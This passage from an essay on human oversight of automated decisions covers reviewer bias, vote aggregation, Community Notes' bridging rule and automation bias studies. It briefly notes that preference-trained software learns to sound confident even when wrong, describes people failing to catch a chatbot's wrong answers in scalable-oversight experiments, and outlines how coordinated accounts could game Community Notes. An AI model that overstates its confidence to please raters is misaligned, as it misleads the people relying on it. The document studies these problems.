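The entropy of the software's estimate, p, is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.99, so by this measure reviewing an uncertain claim yields about twelve times as much information as reviewing a confident one. But the measure depends on the software's estimate. If the software assigns a 99% probability that a traveller from Belfast has emigrated because it has no record of her crossing the land border, active learning will never pick her case. The agency should therefore choose some of the 200 cases at random.

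An agency can also treat its reviewers' final decisions as the right answers and train the next version of the software on them. This costs very little, but it puts the reviewers' mistakes into the training data. In the earlier example of an agency that checks 1,500 payment cut-offs, reviewers caught 45 of 75 errors and wrongly blocked more than 140 correct decisions. About three in four of their overrides would be false training examples, and the 30 errors they missed would be labelled correct.

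**Learning from preferences.** Sometimes there is no single right answer, such as when software drafts a letter to a claimant. A reviewer can then compare two drafts and say which is better. A common method gives each draft a score, s, and assumes that:

probability that she prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A's score is 2 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit her choices, then adjusts the software to write drafts that score well. The software learns what she prefers, which isn't always what is best for the claimant. If she likes confident letters, it will learn to sound confident even when it is wrong.

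### When outcomes are missing

This gets harder when an agency finds out whether it was right in only some of its decisions. Suppose it cuts off 1,000 people, of whom 400 were eligible. Half of those 400 appeal and win. The other 200 don't appeal, perhaps because they can't read the letter or have given up. The agency's records show an error rate of 20% when the true rate is 40%. If it trains new software on these records, the software will treat the people who didn't appeal as correctly cut off. If many of those 200 eligible people speak little English, the software may become more likely to cut off others who speak little English.

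Court data have a similar gap, because nobody finds out whether a defendant the judge detained would have come back for trial. Eisemann and colleagues point out a similar problem with old mammograms. If only the AI flags a scan as suspicious, researchers usually can't tell whether it was right, because nobody called the woman back for tests. PRAIM avoided much of this problem by having radiologists act on the alerts.

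An agency can do something similar by fully investigating a random sample of its decisions, including those nobody has challenged. This is cheap and fairly harmless for benefits decisions, but releasing defendants at random to see who commits a crime is harder to justify.

### When most reviewers share a bias

More data won't help if the people who supply the answers lean the same way. Keswani and colleagues show this with a simple model. There are two groups of cases, and every reviewer is biased against one of them. Reviewers are always right about the group they aren't biased against and right only half the time about the other. A fraction α of the reviewers, more than half, are biased against group 0, and the rest are biased against group 1. If the system assigns each case to a reviewer at random, its accuracy is:

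- group 1: α + 0.5 × (1 − α)
- group 0: (1 − α) + 0.5 × α

The difference in accuracy between the two groups is α − 0.5, where α is the share of reviewers biased against group 0. If 70% of reviewers are biased, the system is correct for 85% of group 1 and only 65% of group 0. Keswani and colleagues prove that retraining the system on the reviewers' own decisions doesn't reduce this 20-point gap. The system has no other source of truth, so it can't detect that the majority is wrong.

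Their solution is to give the system rough information at the start about who is likely to be good at which cases. In the same example, if an unbiased reviewer is ten times as likely as a biased one to get a given case, the gap falls to about 7 points. An agency might base this information on expertise, or on whether a moderator knows the dialect of a post. But knowing a dialect doesn't guarantee fairness. It would be safer to have every reviewer judge a shared set of cases whose answers the agency has established independently, and assign work according to the results.

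## The case for many overseers and many algorithms

If most reviewers share a bias, as in Keswani and colleagues' model, collecting more of their decisions won't remove it. Supporters of a fourth view hope to avoid this by aggregating, or combining into one, the judgments of reviewers or algorithms that differ from one another.

One caseworker may distrust young men, another may distrust people who write badly, and a third may be fair but tired. A claimant whose case goes to only one of them is exposed to that person's faults. If all three vote, the other two can overrule a prejudice that only one of them has. Appeal courts sit in panels and criminal courts use juries partly for this reason.

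Variety among algorithms can help even when nobody combines their answers. Suppose five banks each use different software, and each program wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants. If the programs' errors are independent, only about 1 creditworthy applicant in 100,000 is rejected by all five banks. If the banks all use the same program, 1 in 10 is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) traces this concern about "algorithmic monoculture" to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan.

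### What averaging removes

Suppose n assessors each estimate how many days a claimant spent abroad. Each assessor's error is a shared bias, B, plus a deviation that varies from case to case and averages zero. The deviations have variance s², which is the average of their squares. Any two assessors' deviations have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

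Averaging the estimates leaves B as it was. The variance of the average deviation comes from adding up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances and dividing by n²:

[n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²] / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding the squared bias gives the mean squared error of the average:

B² + s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Only the (1 − r)/n part shrinks as the group grows. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and calls the part that remains, r × s², the "correlation floor".

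If the shared bias is 5 days, s is 12 days and r is 0.3, one assessor has a mean squared error of 25 + 144 = 169, or a typical error of 13 days. Averaging the judgments of 25 assessors reduces the mean squared error to about 72, or a typical error of 8.5 days. Adding more assessors cannot reduce the mean squared error below about 68, because the squared bias contributes 25 and the correlated part of their errors contributes 43.

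Adding an equal number of assessors who lean the other way, with a bias of −3 days, reduces the average bias from 5 days to 1, and so the squared bias from 25 to 1. The table assumes the correlation between any two people is still 0.3.

| Number of assessors | All biased by +5 | Half biased by +5, half by −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 119 | 95 |
| 4 | 93 | 69 |
| 10 | 78 | 54 |
| 50 | 70 | 46 |
| No limit | 68 | 44 |

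Four assessors from the mixed group do better than 25 from the original one. An agency with 25 like-minded assessors would gain a lot from hiring 25 who lean the other way, but almost nothing from hiring 25 more of the same kind.

The new assessors can reduce the average bias without being better than the old ones, as long as they err in a different direction. If their bias were +3 instead of −3, the average bias would be 4 and its square 16, a much smaller improvement. People of different ages and backgrounds may still share a bias if they had the same training or work from the same records. For example, everyone who relied on HMRC's flight data would have shared a bias.

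Correlated errors limit what an organisation can gain by consulting several AI models. Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models from different companies, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that he cites for human forecasters. At that correlation, with the other numbers unchanged, the error would stay above about 136 however many models the organisation consulted.

### When a majority vote makes things worse

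Many decisions are yes or no, so a group has to vote instead of averaging. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when this helps. If n voters (an odd number) decide independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), adding up every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters, about 75% with 11, and about 98% with 101.

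This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, reverses when p is below one half, because voting favors the more common answer whether or not it is correct. If each of the 11 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

A group can have good average accuracy and still do badly on one kind of case. Suppose reviewers each decide 60% of ordinary claimants' cases correctly, but only 40% for claimants who often cross a land border, who make up a fifth of the total. Replacing a single reviewer with a majority vote of 11 raises overall accuracy from 56% to about 65%, but lowers accuracy for the border crossers from 40% to about 25%. The gap between the two groups grows from 20 percentage points to about 51, although no reviewer has become more biased.

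An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would think the vote had worked. It should not put a decision to a vote if most of its reviewers get that kind of case wrong.

The theorem also assumes that voters decide independently. If all 11 reviewers read the same summary and follow it, they amount to one voter.

### Weighting people by reliability

A majority vote gives a careless reviewer as much influence as a careful one. Suppose a claimant is equally likely to be eligible or ineligible, and three reviewers assess him and make independent errors. One reviewer, who is right 90% of the time, says he is eligible. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, say he isn't. The first reviewer's answer gives odds of 9 to 1 in his favour, and the other two together give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 against him. The combined odds are 9 / 2.25 = 4 to 1 that he is eligible, but the majority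 vote rejects him.

This calculation requires knowing how reliable each person is. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate that without knowing any of the right answers. As Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, set it out, the model gives each person i a table of probabilities:

π(i, k, k′) = probability that person i answers k′ when the truth is k

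A computer can start by treating the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct. It estimates everyone's table by comparing their answers with the provisional ones, then uses the tables to recalculate how likely each answer is to be true. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing.

The table can correct for a person's bias as well as for carelessness. A reviewer might call 95% of ineligible claimants ineligible, but also 40% of eligible ones. When she says "ineligible", the odds of ineligibility rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. When she says "eligible", the odds of eligibility rise by a factor of 0.60/0.05, or 12, because she rarely calls an ineligible claimant eligible.

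Ueda and colleagues compared the Dawid-Skene method with simple voting on questions that online workers had answered. On 800 questions about whether one sentence followed from another, with five answers per question, voting got 84.5% right and Dawid-Skene 89.9%. With only two answers per question, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than voting (75.7% against 76.9%), perhaps because there was too little overlap between workers to judge how reliable each one was. On a test of word meanings, voting with five answers was already right 99% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement.

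The method can't detect a bias that most reviewers share, because it measures a reviewer's reliability by agreement with the other reviewers. If nine out of ten reviewers misread the Belfast cases and the tenth looks up the payroll record, her answers will differ from the provisional ones and the computer will give them less weight.

### Choosing whose judgments count

Sometimes people disagree because they have different standards, not because some of them are careless. For example, the people a joke mocks may find it abusive when others don't. Software trained on majority opinion will then follow whichever group supplied the most ratings.

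In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues at Stanford proposed a method called jury learning. They train a model to predict how each rater in a group would judge a new post. The designer then chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The software selects raters who fit, predicts their votes and combines them.

A jury's make-up can decide the result. Suppose 80% of the people a post mocks would call it abusive, but only 30% of everyone else would. If the mocked group makes up a tenth of the raters, a typical jury of 12 gives about four votes for removing the post, and it stays up. If the designer reserves six seats for the group, the expected number of votes for removal rises to 6.6, and removal becomes more likely.

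Jury learning requires the designer to state whose judgments count, whereas in ordinary training this depends on who happened to rate the posts. It doesn't determine whose judgments *should* count. The jurors are also simulated, and the model may predict a group's views badly if it was trained on few ratings from that group.

### The bridging rule of Community Notes

Community Notes, a large-scale system on X (formerly Twitter), lets volunteers write short corrections or explanations for posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful or not, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta has adopted a similar system in the United States.

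Twitter started the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a note needed at least 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Outside researchers pointed out that a coordinated group could exploit this. Twitter replaced the rule on 28 February 2022 with the one that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. They treat a "helpful" rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predict the rating that user u will give note n:

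predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how lenient this rater is.
- i_n is how helpful the note is, apart from anyone's viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

Nobody tells the system what the raters' politics are. A computer finds the values that best fit the past ratings by minimising this quantity, added up over all of them:

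(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The last two terms penalize large values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoint numbers, so the computer attributes as much of a note's support as it can to shared viewpoints before attributing any to the note's general helpfulness. In the 2022 version, Twitter showed a note if i_n was at least 0.40.

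Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 10 have a viewpoint of −1, and μ + i_u is 0.4 for all of them. All 90 call a note helpful and all 10 call it unhelpful, so it has 90% support and would pass the old rule. Leaving the penalties aside, the ratings fit perfectly with i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0.5:

- for the 90 raters, 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1
- for the 10 raters, 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0

The note's helpfulness score is only 0.1, so it stays hidden. Another note also has 90% support, but from 81 of the 90 raters with one viewpoint and 9 of the 10 with the other. Viewpoint explains none of that support, so f_n is 0 and the helpfulness score, i_n, is 0.5, which is high enough for the note to appear.

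According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still gives each rater only one viewpoint number, which divides raters into two camps, but it expects to add more numbers as its data grow. When Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second number, it barely improved their predictions. But a single scale can miss other disagreements. A note about a religious dispute might win support from both political camps while most members of the smaller religion reject it.

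### How well the bridging rule works

The best evidence that bridging picks better notes than a plain vote comes from a survey experiment in December 2021 with 7,387 Twitter users. Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, showed some users a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. Notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule, which did no better than the average for all the notes tested. Supporters of both parties also found the bridging notes more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

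In a second survey, in April 2022, the notes reduced agreement by a smaller 26%. That survey tested only notes that the bridging method had scored highly, so it can't show whether the method's advantage over the old rule had shrunk.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the rule change with the seven months after it. A score for how clearly contributors were divided into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of their interactions that were negative rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators rated 80 notes from each period and scored the later ones higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rest of the platform was changing too, so the new rule may not have caused all of these differences.

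X displays few of the Community Notes that people write. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 8.9% of those written by people and 18.0% of those written by AI accounts, which it first allowed in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 90% of the 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 also never appeared.

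Most hidden notes never got enough ratings for a decision. Among human-written notes that did get one, 68.5% passed. The R Street Institute also describes notes with dozens of mostly positive ratings that the algorithm held back because nearly all the support came from one side. A low publication rate isn't necessarily a failure, though, because many notes may be wrong or unnecessary.

Elections are a hard test for a rule that needs both sides to agree. The monitoring company NewsGuard looked at 189 posts that spread false claims about the American midterm elections in October 2026. Only 13 displayed a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Bridging can be responsible for a missing note only if someone wrote one and one camp blocked it. NewsGuard's count doesn't separate those cases, among the other 176 posts, from posts that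 nobody wrote a note for.

When a note does appear, it works well. Chuai and colleagues studied 237,180 posts that received notes, along with their reposts. A note cut a post's later spread by an average of 61.2%, according to the University of Giessen's summary, *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media*. A 2024 preprint by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. This provides stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after count.

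But notes usually arrive late. Bertani and colleagues cite research which found that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, while reposting has a half-life of about 6 hours. If the number of reposts still to come halves every 6 hours, a note that stops 61% of the remaining reposts will prevent about 31% of all reposts when it appears after 6 hours, but only about 3% when it appears after 26 hours.

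Delays can be longer in an emergency. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, sampled popular false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only 10% got a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

X can tell people afterwards that they saw something false, which may correct some beliefs but can't undo the spread. Elon Musk, its owner, said in July 2026 that X would send a direct message to anyone who had interacted with a post that later received a note, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026).

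### Who belongs to the crowd

A crowd can cancel biases only if its members have different ones, so whoever selects the members strongly influences the result. In the 2022 version of Community Notes, Twitter first calculated provisional results, then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those results less than 66% of the time. This and a similar test for note writers removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. These filters keep out careless or malicious raters, but they can also remove people who were right when most others were wrong.

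People who volunteer the most may not be the best judges. In two of the four datasets that Ueda and colleagues examined, the workers who answered the most questions tended to be less accurate, and some who answered many did no better than guessing. Giving less weight to answers from people who were likely to answer raised the accuracy of simple voting on the sentence questions from 76.9% to 80.9% when there were two answers per question. But in their simulations, this correction made results worse when the busiest people were also the most accurate. An agency would need some known correct answers to find out whether its own busiest reviewers are more or less accurate than the rest.

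AI accounts have also changed who writes the notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Human volunteers still rate the notes, so people from both camps have to accept them, but raters can only choose from what someone has written. If the eight accounts tend to overlook the same topics or languages, posts on those topics or in those languages will go uncorrected however varied the raters are.

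### Manipulation

A group that wants to win a simple vote only has to bring enough accounts. The bridging rule makes this harder, because a thousand accounts that always agree count as one camp. An attacker could get around it by running two sets of accounts, having them disagree about ordinary notes for several weeks, and then having both support the note that matters. This takes more time and effort than winning a simple vote, but a government or a well-funded campaign could do it.

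Blocking a note is easier than getting one published, because a note needs support from both camps and either can keep it hidden by refusing to rate it helpful. Politicians whose supporters reject every correction will therefore receive fewer published notes than politicians whose supporters are more willing to accept them, even if both lie equally often.

Honest contributors may also respond to the rules in ways the designers didn't intend. Newcomers to Community Notes must earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus. Bertani and colleagues suggest that this encourages people to rate notes as unhelpful, because spotting one obvious flaw takes less work than checking whether a note's sources support it.

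### Experts in a crowd

Putting an expert in a group of laypeople and counting everyone's vote equally can waste the expertise. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time and ten laypeople are each right 60% of the time. If all 11 vote independently, the majority is right only about 82% of the time, so asking the expert alone would be better.

Weighting solves this if the weights are accurate. The expert's answer then counts as odds of 19 to 1 and each layperson's as 1.5 to 1, so the laypeople overrule her only when at least nine of the ten disagree with her. But weights estimated from agreement alone could be badly wrong here, since an expert who knows something most people don't will often disagree with them.

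Research on fact-checking supports both crowds and experts. Wojcik and colleagues cite one study in which a large enough panel of informed laypeople did better than three expert journalists, and another in which well-informed online workers, even with help from algorithms, did worse than professional fact-checkers. *Community Notes* (2025) cites research finding that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some subjects.

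Crowds also rely on work experts have already done. The R Street Institute found that AI-written notes often cite Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. If a platform stops paying professional fact-checkers because it has a crowd, the crowd may lose some of its best sources. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, has said Community Notes is not an adequate replacement.

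### Shared responsibility

When 11 people vote to stop a family's benefit, each can deflect blame by pointing out that the other 10 had a say. The agency could partly avoid this by treating the vote as advice to one official who is accountable for the decision, and by holding a senior official accountable for the choice of reviewers and voting rule.

Reviewers may also check less carefully when they know others will look at the same case. One careful reviewer might catch 60% of a machine's errors. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would together catch 84%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 35%, together they would catch about 58%, slightly fewer than the careful reviewer working alone. Hiding the reviewers' answers from one another keeps them from copying, but it won't stop them from relying on each other to catch errors.

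A crowd of overseers is also expensive. The benefits agency in the earlier example couldn't afford even a second check of every payment cut-off, so it would have to reserve panels for the most harmful or disputed decisions.

### When people disagree about values

The averaging formula measures how far a group's answer is from the correct one, so it applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a claimant spent 12 weeks abroad. Two caseworkers can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether missing an appointment to visit a sick friend deserves a penalty. Neither is necessarily making an error, so there may be no error to cancel by combining their answers.

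Amin and colleagues accept that there is no objective truth about whether a comment is toxic, so they try to estimate the share of a group's members who would call it toxic. That question has a right answer, and averaging can help to find it. But if 70% of one group and 30% of another find a comment toxic, the average of 50% describes neither group and doesn't determine whether a website should delete the comment.

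Each way of combining judgments therefore favours some people's values over others'. A majority vote favours the larger group, and jury learning favours the people the designer puts on the jury. The bridging rule favours what both camps can accept, so it often does nothing about the subjects that divide them most. ISD suggests that people may trust Community Notes partly because it avoids controversy, and that they might trust it less if notes appeared more often.

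Doing nothing is an acceptable result for a note, because the post stays up and people can keep arguing about it, but a benefits office can't leave a claim undecided forever. If two opposing camps of reviewers had to agree before the office stopped a payment, deadlock would favour the claimant. If they had to agree before it started one, deadlock would leave the claimant with nothing. The office would have to choose one of these rules before anyone voted, and having many reviewers wouldn't make that choice neutral.

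## Whether reviewers notice the machine's errors

Somebody has to notice when the machine is wrong, whether an agency uses one reviewer or eleven. The students in Skitka's flight experiment often missed errors, but they were working in a simplified simulation and nobody's safety depended on them. People closer to the real work have a mixed record. Hotline staff in one American county made good decisions despite many wrong risk scores, while doctors in several experiments accepted wrong advice about sounds and images they could check for themselves.

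### When staff corrected wrong scores

The best field evidence that reviewers can notice a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what staff did when their software displayed wrong scores. Green cites this evaluation as a rare success.

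The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It uses public records to estimate two risks for each child: that the authorities will remove the child from home, and that someone will call the hotline about the child again. It converts each risk to a score from 1 to 20 and shows staff the highest score. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the call for investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

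A fault then created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool miscalculated facts such as a family's history with the child welfare system. The researchers later worked out which scores it should have displayed. Most of the displayed scores were close to the right ones, but counts in a follow-up paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), imply that only about 22% were exactly right. The fault also hid more than two thirds of the flags that should have appeared.

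This let the researchers compare calls that looked equally risky on the screen but weren't. If staff had followed the tool, they would have investigated these calls at the same rate. But among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well. Of the calls they investigated in this range, more than half of those with scores that were too low led the county to offer services, compared with 15% of the rest.

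It is less clear that staff caught the tool's mistakes when it exaggerated the risk. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake. Only 41 flags were mistaken, according to the follow-up paper, so the difference could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, Fogliato and colleagues found signs that a mistaken flag made staff more likely to investigate, but the sample was too small to be sure. Staff may have been reluctant to close these calls because they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

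The follow-up also found that the fault didn't affect calls at random. Among calls with the same correct score, those whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated and, once investigated, about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. These families were apparently at higher risk than even the correct score suggested. The study therefore can't measure exactly how much a wrong score sways people, but it does show that staff weren't blindly following the displayed score.

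The workers had good information because they had heard the call and could look up the family's correct records in the county's own system. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who heard a serious allegation and found a worrying history could investigate regardless of the score, even without knowing that the software was faulty.

This other information also affected which families the county investigated. Fogliato and colleagues simulated decisions made by the tool alone, with the same total number of calls investigated, and compared them with the county's actual decisions before and after it introduced the tool.

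| Share of calls investigated | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Racial gap | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| Economic gap | 5 points | 1 point | 11 points |

The tool didn't change the racial gap, and the apparent fall in the economic gap could be due to chance. But both gaps were smaller than if the tool had decided alone. This was because staff gave weight to things the score left out, not because they followed the score more closely for one group than for another. They were still more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than another call with the same score, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that their decisions were fair.

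### When doctors missed them

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a reliable machine starts to fail. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

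The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They had written its recommendations themselves, and made them steadily worse. The AI was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. As an extra clue in the last block, they paired each sound with a picture of a different recording. They randomly assigned half of the participants to see the AI's answer first. The other half classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise their own.

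Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people did before seeing its advice. There were only two possible answers, so in the last block they must have ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time.

In the group that judged first, the accuracy of people's initial answers didn't change significantly over the four blocks, so the recordings hadn't become noticeably harder. But people became less confident in those answers, and their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. They may have taken the growing number of disagreements with the AI as a sign that they were doing badly.

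Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

This was a small laboratory study in which the AI's accuracy collapsed within 40 recordings, and participants couldn't examine the patient. A doctor at a bedside would have more information. She might also be busier, and a real fault could be much harder to spot than one that makes the AI wrong every time.

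An earlier experiment found even larger effects among radiologists. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

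| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare the radiologists' performance with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done without any. The AI was also fictitious, and after the first ten cases it was wrong far more often than the radiologists had reason to expect.

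Later studies have found the same pattern in other kinds of diagnosis, but not always on the same scale. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants first interpreted X-rays on their own and then saw the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback reduced their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. These drops are much smaller than the radiologists', but they were measured against the participants' own earlier answers.

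### When deferring makes sense

A doctor who gives way to a machine that is right 96% of the time isn't necessarily being careless. Let m be the probability that the machine is right about a yes-or-no question, and h the probability that the reviewer is right. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the probability that the reviewer is the one who is right is:

h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)]

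The top line is the chance that the reviewer is right and the machine wrong. The bottom line adds the chance of the reverse. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Machine's accuracy | Chance that the reviewer is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 96% | 14% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 50% | 80% |

Someone who believed the advertised accuracy of 96% would reasonably defer to the machine in most disagreements, but should have kept to their own judgment once its accuracy had dropped to 60%. The more serious mistake participants made in the heart-sound trial was therefore failing to notice that the machine had become less accurate overall. Reviewers can't easily learn this from single cases unless someone tells them whether they or the machine was right.

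The same calculation explains why it is hard to check a machine that knows more than the reviewer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, then questioned an early OpenAI chatbot for as long as they liked and answered again. They knew that the chatbot was usually but not always right. When the researchers had put the questions to it directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

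Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the chatbot. They would have reached 75% by asking it each question and copying the answer. They were more willing to accept its answers when these were right, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But they correctly answered only 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot got wrong.

Participants detected the chatbot's errors in only 40 of the 72 conversations where they were right, or about a fifth of all 192. In those 40, they noticed that the chatbot contradicted itself or pieced together the right answer from the information it gave. In another 20, the chatbot had switched to arguing for the right answer. In the other 12, participants were right for reasons such as clicking the wrong button, already knowing the answer or guessing.

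In a second experiment, people could research a chatbot's answers online, and half of them also received the chatbot's guidance on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

This kind of research, known as scalable oversight, looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Bowman and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that people who consulted a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone, and suggested that skilful questioning had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer factual questions correctly.

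They suspect that many participants simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them. This works well as long as people know things the chatbot doesn't, but less well as chatbots learn more. The reanalysis weakens the case that participants had learned to spot the chatbot's errors. It doesn't prove that questioning the chatbot was useless, because people probably asked more about the questions they found hardest.

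### Not looking, and looking but giving way

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways people follow a machine when it is wrong. In *weak* automation bias, a person doesn't consult contrary evidence that is easy to find. In *strong* automation bias, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway.

A caseworker who approves a benefit cut-off without opening the claimant's file shows the weak form of automation bias. If she opens it, sees recent payslips from a British employer and still approves the cut-off because she assumes the computer knows better, she shows the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues compare the first to negligence. They find the second more troubling because she has handed over a judgment that was her duty to make. They also point out that errors caused by an unreasonable workload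 don't really count as automation bias. If she had 30 seconds per case and no chance to open the file, her employer is at fault.

They give a military example that fits the strong form. During the 2003 Iraq War, the American Patriot missile system misclassified a British and an American aircraft as enemies, and three aircrew died. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classifications even though they had seen errors in some of its displays.

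Researchers can rarely distinguish the two forms from experiments, which record what people decided but not what they looked at. The heart-sound trial comes closer to separating them, because one group listened to each recording and gave an answer before the AI contradicted them. Failing to check the recording therefore doesn't explain why they abandoned correct answers.

### Why some reviewers do better

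The hotline staff differed from the people in the experiments in several ways, so no study can show exactly how much each difference matters. Independent information is the most convincing explanation. The staff had the call and the correct records, while the people questioning a chatbot about Lojban had almost nothing except the chatbot. But the online research experiment suggests that independent information helps only if the reviewer can judge it.

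Reviewers have good reason to trust a machine that is rarely wrong, which makes them less likely to catch its errors. Frequent errors give them more chances to become suspicious, but in the heart-sound trial, most people failed to report a problem even after the AI had been wrong ten times in a row.

The participants got no feedback, since each trial ended with their own ratings and not with the correct diagnosis. Officials who use RisCanvi, a Spanish system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, are in a similar position. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials don't see the 18% figure when they use the system, and an official who never learns what happened to the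 people she assessed can't find out when to distrust it. The two figures don't prove that officials miss most of the system's errors, since it may be right about most low-risk prisoners.

Feedback alone may not be enough for reviewers to notice the machine's errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) conclude in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

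Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier research that found time pressure makes people rely more on machines. But more time doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors. The heart-sound participants could replay each recording as often as they wanted, and people questioning the chatbot spent about seven minutes on each question.

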